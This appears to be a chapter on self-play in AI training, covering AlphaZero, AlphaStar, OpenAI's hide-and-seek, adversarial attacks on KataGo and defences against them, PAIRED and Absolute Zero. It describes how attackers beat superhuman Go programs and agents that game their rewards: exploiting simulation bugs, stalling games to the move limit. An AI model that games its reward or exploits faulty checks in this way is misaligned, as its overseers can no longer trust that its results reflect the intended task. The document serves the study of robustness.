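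People still supplied some knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a scoring method, the board's grid layout, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. People also designed the search and the network. But nobody had to choose training problems, because every game started from an empty board, and the network started untrained. Human choices can enter a loop in four places. Here the rules determined two of them, who wins and what is true, and people contributed almost nothing to the other two, the choice of problems and the network's starting knowledge.

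*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version that did not use the rotations and reflections, because chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, lack those symmetries. AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's safeguard of replacing the current best network only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 test games. Instead, it kept updating one network. In 100-game matches, it beat the leading chess and shogi programs and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

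| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days) | 60 | none | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. A single chip would have needed more than two years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. This generality applies to the method, since AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each game.

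### Whether a closed loop can learn anything new

Self-play in Go creates no new information. No data comes in from outside, so whatever the program knows at the end must have been there at the start. This is a common objection to self-play, but it isn't much of a limit in Go, because the program starts with the rules, and they already determine what perfect play is.

In a smaller game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters wins at once. A player facing three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player facing four or five can leave three, and so wins. The same reasoning shows that the player to move loses whenever the pile is a multiple of three. The rules imply this pattern without stating it, and finding it takes some work.

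The same backward reasoning, known as min-max, would solve Go if anyone could carry it out. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, note that a designer who could traverse the whole game tree this way would need no training scheme. Self-play approximates this method with a feasible amount of computation. Its estimates first become reliable near the end of the game, when few moves remain, and its estimates for earlier positions build on those.

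The approximation is very partial. *Learning to Play* puts the number of chess positions at about $10^{47}$. AlphaZero's training in chess used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion, so the network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the total. Nothing guarantees that it generalises correctly to positions that self-play rarely reaches, and attackers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

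This reply to the objection depends on having a grounded check. Without one, extra computation may make the players agree without making them right.

### Why an equal opponent helps, and when it doesn't

A model learns nothing from puzzles it always solves or always fails, and it learns little from games against a much stronger or weaker opponent. If a beginner wins one game in a hundred against a champion, each result carries on average about 0.08 bits of information, because the beginner can usually predict it. A result between equal players carries one bit.

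A program that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent, so the difficulty rises as the program improves, and nobody has to design a curriculum. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero mostly focused on capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed an understanding of territory, and by 70 hours they involved several complicated fights at once.

A copy also has the same blind spots. If neither player knows how to punish a mistake, the mistake does not affect the result, so training does not discourage it. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's proposals at the start of each search so that any move may be tried. This should help with simple oversights but may not help when punishing the mistake takes thirty accurate moves.

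Self-play can also cycle, like the rock-paper-scissors players described earlier. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Paper then scores $r-s$ a round on average, scissors scores $p-r$, and rock scores $s-p$. These scores add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and that move wins on average. They are all zero only when each move has a probability of one third. Training against the latest copy never reaches that mixture, because the best reply to a player who always makes the same move is to always play the move that beats it.

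### Keeping the old opponents

Fictitious play, a remedy from the 1950s, makes each new player the best reply to the average of all earlier players. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first player plays rock and ties between best replies go to the move not just used, the first ten players play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. Picking one of these ten at random each round gives the 40–30–30 mixture from the earlier example, which has an exploitability of 0.1 points a round. After a hundred players, the exploitability is 0.01.

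Only the collection of players becomes hard to exploit, because each player still makes the same move every time and would lose every round to an opponent who knew which player it was facing. To get this protection, a designer has to keep the old players and choose among them at random, or train one player that varies its own moves at random.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built on this idea for AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). StarCraft II is a computer strategy game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. In their tests, plain self-play produced strong players that were more prone to losing to old versions of themselves.

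AlphaStar trained in a league of almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies from earlier in training. Its main agents played more often against the opponents they were losing to. Other agents, called main exploiters, played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, because if it won with one odd trick, the main agents kept facing that trick until they could handle it.

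The league still relied on human data. A player who has learned to fight with ground units gets worse at first when switching to aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training every agent to imitate human games, and later penalised agents for departing from the human style of play. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and the league raised this to 99.8%.

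These rankings came from anonymous online matches, so opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Inside the league, the main exploiters won less as training went on, which is encouraging but could also mean that the exploiters weren't good enough. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* provides some support for the second explanation, reporting that exploiters with specific goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's had been.

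### The spinning top

AlphaGo Zero needed no league, and Silver and colleagues report that its training did not oscillate as earlier work had led them to expect. This stability needs explaining because Go has many cycles of strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

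In the proof, two players begin by filling their own halves of the board. Each half has 180 points, and the order in which a player fills them can encode a number of about 1,000 bits, which the player uses to announce its strategy. Both players then look up the intended winner in a shared table, and the other player loses on purpose, resigning if necessary. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain an enormous cycle.

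Nobody would play Go like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues agree that such strategies are weak. They hypothesize that most of the cycles occur among middling players. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many styles at that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrows at higher strengths, where a stronger player beats a weaker one almost regardless of style.

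Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beat the other three. A learner that only has to beat its latest predecessor can still cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. If it has to beat its last two predecessors with the same move, and they played rock and paper, only dynamite beats both. With larger cycles, the learner may have to beat more predecessors. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in a game made of such layers, the learner is guaranteed to progress if it has to beat a population at least as large as the widest layer it still has to cross.

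They tested the idea on simplified versions of real games, each built from about 1,000 sampled players. At every step, they replaced the population's oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled in all of these games, but above a certain size nearly every run converged on the best players. No population was large enough to converge in an artificial game with no narrow tip, while a population of one was enough in an artificial game with no cycles.

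On this account, AlphaGo Zero avoided cycling because its tree search kept it out of the wide middle, where a blundering player can beat one opponent and lose to the next for no deep reason. AlphaStar faced a much harder search problem and needed both human games and a league. The account is plausible, but measuring the width of Go's layers would require traversing the game tree, which nobody can do. To place the famous programs on the spinning top, Czarnecki and colleagues also assume that each project ended with roughly the best possible player. Later defeats of superhuman Go programs make that assumption doubtful.

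### Hide-and-seek

Go's rules are exact, and a program can apply them perfectly. But most tasks people care about take place in the physical world, which a training loop usually has to simulate. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI set up a game of hide-and-seek between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena containing walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

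At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned anything directly for using boxes or ramps.

Over hundreds of millions of games, each side repeatedly found an answer to the other.

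| New behaviour | Games played, roughly |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| Seekers climb in over a ramp | 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 to 130 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

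Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. That defence held for about 250 million games before the seekers broke it. A long period without a successful attack in an adversarial loop is therefore weak evidence that a defence is sound.

The agents never learned the ramp defence when training batches were small, and fewer of the strategies appeared when the arena was less random.

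The researchers also compared hide-and-seek with a form of curiosity that rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only the positions of boxes, but largely stopped when it counted everything they could observe. Hide-and-seek didn't need a person to single out boxes in the reward, because moving them helped agents against their opponents.

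Box surfing works because the simulation lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box while gripping it can therefore push itself along and take the box with it, which a person on a real box could not do. Two of the six stages, the surfing and the defence against it, exist only because of this shortcut in the simulation.

Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings describes other exploits. Some hiders removed the ramps from the arena by abusing the way the simulation handles contact between objects. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. Before the team added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. The team had to write this penalty into the objective by hand because the visibility rule had allowed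 a way of winning that they did not want.

### How far the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues also tested the trained agents on five new tasks outside the game but in the same simulated world. They trained the agents further on each task and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents trained by curiosity.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the curious agents and the agents starting from scratch on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they took a little longer than the agents starting from scratch to reach the same final score.

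The shelter result is the most informative, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI acknowledges that they could not use this skill outside the game without a lot of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of their behaviour to separate easily. They expect more varied environments to help, which is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it.

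AlphaZero's skills were just as narrow, since its chess network could not play Go. That matters less when the training game is the task one wants done. In Go the two are nearly identical, although DeepMind had to train with a slightly different scoring method from the one used in tournaments, because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops early. An odd winning move under those rules is a discovery about Go, but in a simulation it may reveal something about the world or only a programmer's shortcut, and it earns the same reward either way. Self-play finds strategies that the rules allow, including ones their author never intended, so a more capable player is also more likely to find the bugs.

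## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to defend them

Self-play does not test a program against an opponent trained solely to beat the finished, frozen version of it. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. It is designed to make one particular program perform badly, and need not play well otherwise. Researchers first trained adversarial policies against simulated robots, then against Go programs far stronger than any human. In the Go experiments, which run to 2024, none of the defences tested withstood a newly trained attacker.

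### An opponent that lies down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that an earlier project had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Both had trained against randomly chosen old versions of each other for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. Because the frozen runner no longer learns, it is a fixed part of the environment, and the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

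The original blocker won 47% of games. The new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the original blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the attacker, so the attacker must have been winning by influencing what the runner observed. A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, and training had found particular postures that disrupted this runner.

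Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the original blocker. Training against both opponents prevented most of the forgetting. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this change in tactics encouraging because tripping is a physical tactic that does not depend on confusing the runner.

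The robots were clumsy by human standards, so it remained possible that only weak players could be exploited this easily.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is a much better test of that possibility. It learns from self-play and search, much as AlphaZero did. Its strength depends on the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines before each move, and it is superhuman at about a hundred visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

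The attacker starts with random weights and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It also searches ahead. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way as the attacker, which is wrong here. Wang and colleagues therefore used KataGo's network to simulate KataGo's turns in the search, sampling each move from the probabilities the network returned. This requires the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

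A random player would learn little from losing to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained the attacker against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. They moved on to stronger versions as the attacker's win rate rose, and later let KataGo use more search.

The first attacker exploited the way games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass, and under the rules used in these matches an area gives a player no points while enemy stones remain in it. The attacker left some hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed because its network put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The attacker then passed too and won on the count. Against KataGo without search, this worked 99.9% of the time after the equivalent of 20 days of training on one V100, a data-centre GPU. That was 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack did not work when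 KataGo used 32 visits of search.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, which stopped the attack completely. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

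In a typical cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, so it starts to run out of empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, as even an amateur would. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which is a large enough loss to decide the game.

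KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the June 2022 KataGo network when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Extra search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later estimated 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

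Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a custom KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that almost guarantees a win for a human professional. Other people used the same attack to beat several more leading Go programs.

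KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and ordinary games, including games with professionals, had not exposed the weakness. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

This is possible because a player's average strength can differ from its worst-case strength. Average strength is how often it wins against the opponents it usually meets, and worst-case strength is how often it wins against the opponent it does worst against. A program that always beats 999 of its 1,000 opponents and always loses to the other has an average win rate of 99.9% and a worst-case win rate of zero.

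Elo ratings measure average strength. Tseng and colleagues' estimates imply a rating of about 5,120 for the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits, compared with a historical human best of 3,877. With that gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,300, but the attacker won 97 in 100. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the attacker averaged about 0.95 points a game, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1.

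Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Czarnecki and colleagues' hypothesis that cycles of this kind become rare among strong players. The result could also mean that KataGo is further from perfect play than its rating suggests, since a nearly perfect player would not lose the ring of stones.

### The min-max formula

The usual way to improve worst-case strength is adversarial training, which means training a system on the attacks that defeat it. The best-known formula comes from image classification, where an attacker alters a picture very slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

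$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ its loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, such as shifting each pixel's brightness by at most a small fixed amount. The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

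Suppose a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture and 0.2 after the worst permitted change. The loss is $-\log 0.9\approx0.11$ in ordinary training, which leaves little to correct, and $-\log 0.2\approx1.61$ in adversarial training, which uses the changed picture.

The method makes image classifiers more resistant to attack but doesn't fully protect them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues called it "somewhat effective" and said it required a lot of computation. A year later, Tseng and colleagues listed image classifiers among the systems that still fail catastrophically under attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) also describes these classifiers as sensitive to adversarial attacks. They may face a trade-off in which resisting attacks reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Go has no such trade-off in principle, because a perfect player would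 be both strong and impossible to exploit.

The corresponding aim in Go is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\alpha\;P(\theta\text{ beats }\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ ranges over all possible opponents. Self-play replaces the worst opponent with a copy of the program. Finding the real worst opponent is much harder than altering a picture. In image classification, a few small adjustments to the pixels usually give a good approximation to the inner step, but in Go the inner step means training a whole new player.

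### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer David Wu began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues report that the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the defended program, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and the attacker won 92% of games. The 92% probably applies to a defender with limited search, because retrained attackers did less well at 4,096 visits.

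| KataGo network | Further training of the attacker | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with much more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

Both attackers in the last two rows started from the May 2023 attacker. Before the final round, Wu had added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training, which cut the December attacker's win rate from 65% to 3%. The next attacker got round this defence by building a larger, oblong ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker had learned slowly because of its long curriculum and some bad luck, so the fall in the amount of training needed may not mean that KataGo was becoming easier to attack. But these figures show no sign that more than a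 year of training on such positions made KataGo harder to attack.

Pelrine could still win by hand. He needed more than twenty attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits by copying the December attacker, but with the larger ring he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not need a ring. In this gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but it can't because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the list of moves forbidden by this rule as part of its input.

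The gift attacker used 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Its success fell sharply above 1,024 visits, and after Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues also had to correct the gift attacker's training by hand. The attacker had learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. Counting those games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%. The games disappeared only when the researchers penalized stalling more than the heaviest possible defeat.

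### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence relied on positions people had collected. Tseng and colleagues automated the process with iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training the attacker against the latest defender and training the defender against the latest attacker. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

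After nine rounds of defence, the defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a low single-digit percentage of games when it had enough search. The team then trained one more attacker in the same series, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The whole series of attackers took 26% as much compute as the defender.

The last attacker had developed alongside the defender, which might have given it an advantage. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders, starting from a version of the original attacker saved before it learned to build rings. With less than 5% of the defender's compute, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, and it also learned to build rings.

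The fresh attacker used 600 visits, slightly more than the defender, but this does not explain its success. It still won 13% of games with no search at all, and a player that was simply stronger would not win by building rings that any amateur can answer.

The defended network did much better with more search. The fresh attacker won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. A second attacker, trained further from the finished original attacker, won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended network. Iterated training therefore stopped the known attacks and made new ones considerably harder to find at high search, but it weakened the network's ordinary play by about 107 Elo points.

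However, the defender is probably not safe at high search. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so there is a weakness at that level for an attacker to find. A stalled attacker can also improve suddenly. The original one made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The process stopped after nine rounds because it required so much computation. Training the defender against known attacks took 282 GPU-days in total, while training attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. Several middle rounds used weak attackers because better ones needed too much computation. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they recommend looking for ways to produce attacks with less computation.

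### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. If Wu is right, a vision transformer might avoid the mistake, because it can relate distant parts of the board directly.

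Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But the original cyclic attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After the attacker was retrained for 409 GPU-days, it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand.

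The team also built a position on a small 11×11 board in which Black is winning and White's stones form a ring. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. The small board makes it less likely that the error arose because the network had too few layers to take in the whole position, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

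As training continued, the transformer grew stronger against ordinary opponents but more vulnerable to the cyclic attack. A convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern.

### Why the weakness persists

With the convolutional network largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. KataGo may have settled on a rough method for judging groups of stones, with errors that the copies it played against never exploited. Such errors can persist even though the rules score every game correctly, because self-play scores only the games that the copies play.

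A professional beat the transformer in one game with an opening sequence known as the Flying Dagger, which had also troubled early versions of KataGo. Wu fixed that weakness by adding positions from the sequence to KataGo's training, and KataGo now starts 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that self-play rarely reaches. The transformer trained without these positions and seems to have developed the same weakness. This is some evidence that KataGo's strength depends partly on a person noticing what self-play had missed.

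The case against self-play still rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. A more direct test would train a Go program against a varied population, as AlphaStar's league did in StarCraft II, and then attack it. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest such methods, but neither team tried them in Go. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against many old versions of their opponents and still lost, so old versions alone probably do not provide enough variety. A league that also trains agents specifically to exploit the others' weaknesses might do better.

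The evidence that the defences generalise poorly is stronger. Across the nine rounds, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can answer one of these attacks can answer nearly all of them, but each change caused the defender new problems. Wang and colleagues had found that rings change the activity of a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network, and that training on ring positions alters the same channels. The network seems to learn something about rings, but what it learns does not apply to every shape a ring can take.

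Lack of variety in self-play could explain how the weakness arose, and poor generalisation would explain why it keeps returning. If both explanations are right, adding a few more examples of each new attack will not be enough unless researchers can produce attacks much faster. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a player fails, without training an attacker. If it worked against KataGo, it could remove the most compute-intensive part of iterated training. The results for KataGo stop at a network from May 2024. The project also began releasing larger networks that month, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

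## Absolute Zero, a model that sets and solves its own coding problems

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model that is learning to reason needs a supply of problems, which people usually write or collect. A proposer could supply the problems instead, but rewarding it whenever the solver fails would encourage impossible problems, like the unsolvable puzzle in the Game of 24.

### Mazes with no way out

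Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this failure in small grid mazes. One network, the adversary, placed an agent, a goal and some walls, and the agent had to find the goal while seeing only nearby squares. When the adversary's reward was the agent's score with the sign reversed, it could maximize its reward by walling off the goal. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) shows one such maze, which no agent could solve. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

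Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second solver. Both solvers try each maze, and the adversary's reward is the regret:

$$\text{regret}=\text{second solver's score}-\text{first solver's score}$$

Strictly, regret is the gap between a player's score and the best possible score, which the second solver's score approximates. An impossible maze gives both solvers zero, so the regret is also zero. The adversary earns a reward only from mazes on which the second solver scores higher than the first.

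Rewarding the adversary for regret also leads it to build easy mazes first. Suppose scores fall with the number of steps taken, so that an expert second solver scores 0.9 on a short maze and 0.5 on a long one, while a beginner scores zero on both. The short maze has the higher regret, so the adversary builds it. Once the beginner also scores 0.9 on it, that maze's regret falls to zero, and the adversary has to move on to the longer one.

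The researchers tested the trained agents on two difficult hand-designed mazes not used in training. PAIRED's agents solved one in 40% of trials and the other in 18%. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. PAIRED still has a weakness, because a maze that is possible but too hard for both solvers also has zero regret.

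An earlier method avoided impossible tasks by making the proposer do each task first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two players Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what she did or, if the world resets, repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes, and Alice earns

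$$R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A)$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the steps each of them took and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the time Alice left him. With a limit of 30 steps and $\gamma=1$, a three-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 27 − 3 = 24, while a ten-step task that he fails earns her 20 − 10 = 10. Her best choice is therefore the simplest task Bob cannot yet do. The method needs a world that can be reversed or reset, and Alice can only set tasks within her own ability.

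### Programs, inputs and outputs

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to both propose and solve problems. Each role has its own prompts, but training updates the same weights for both. Each problem starts from a triplet of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program produces from that input.

One of the paper's example programs changes the numbers in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays the same) and adds up the results. The input [1, 2, 3] gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, 4. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The check accepts either [1, 2, 3] or [4], since both produce 4. In an induction task, the solver gets a short message and several pairs of inputs and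 outputs, and has to write the program. The check also uses pairs that the solver didn't get, so a program that merely lists the given cases will fail.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output, so the model can set a question without knowing the answer. For induction, the proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and the message.

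A task is valid only if its program runs without errors, uses no banned modules, and gives the same output when run twice. Valid tasks go into a store, and prompts for new deduction and abduction tasks include six old tasks and an instruction to write something different. The process started from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged.

Every valid task has a solution, as Alice's tasks do, because the proposer's own input or program is one. The solver may still be unable to find a solution. For example, a program can scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could recover it from the output. The banned list includes two modules made for such scrambling, although Zhao and colleagues give only safety as the reason for the list.

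### Paying for difficulty

To measure how hard a task is, the model tries to solve it eight times. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.125 for seven, and zero for none or all eight.

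This formula is closely related to regret, which Dennis and colleagues estimated as the second solver's best score over several tries minus the first solver's average. If both numbers come from a single solver's eight attempts, the best score is 1 whenever any attempt succeeds, and the average is $\bar r$. The difference equals the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero. The solver's own successful attempts replace the second solver as evidence that a task is possible.

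One success in eight pays the most, but a proposer that aims for it will often end up with none. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's average reward is

$$1-p-(1-p)^8$$

The proposer's expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver's chance of success, $p$, is about 0.26. At $p=0.01$ the expected reward is only 0.07. The proposer therefore does best by writing tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

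The formula cannot distinguish a difficult task from a random one. If a program's output depended on a coin toss, the solver would guess right half the time and the proposer would earn a reward of about 0.5 indefinitely, much like Schmidhuber's controller watching a noisy screen. Running each program twice catches only half of such programs, because two tosses often agree, so the ban on Python's random-number module is important. A long calculation with a yes-or-no answer could cause similar trouble without randomness. If the solver can't follow the calculation, it has to guess, and the task would still pass the filter. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when the filtering of training data fails. The discussion below of loops that reward agreement includes experiments that remove the filter.

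### Better at mathematics after training on code

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they had used in training. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +5.7 |
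| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | +3.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. Among the coder models, that pattern comes entirely from mathematics, since the programming gains stay between 3.6 and 5 points. The 14-billion-parameter coder also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one. The 14-billion Qwen model that is not specialised for code rose from 28.7 to 41.9 in mathematics, finishing close to the coder. Some of the coder's 22.8-point gain may therefore reflect mathematical ability it already had but that rarely appeared in its answers.

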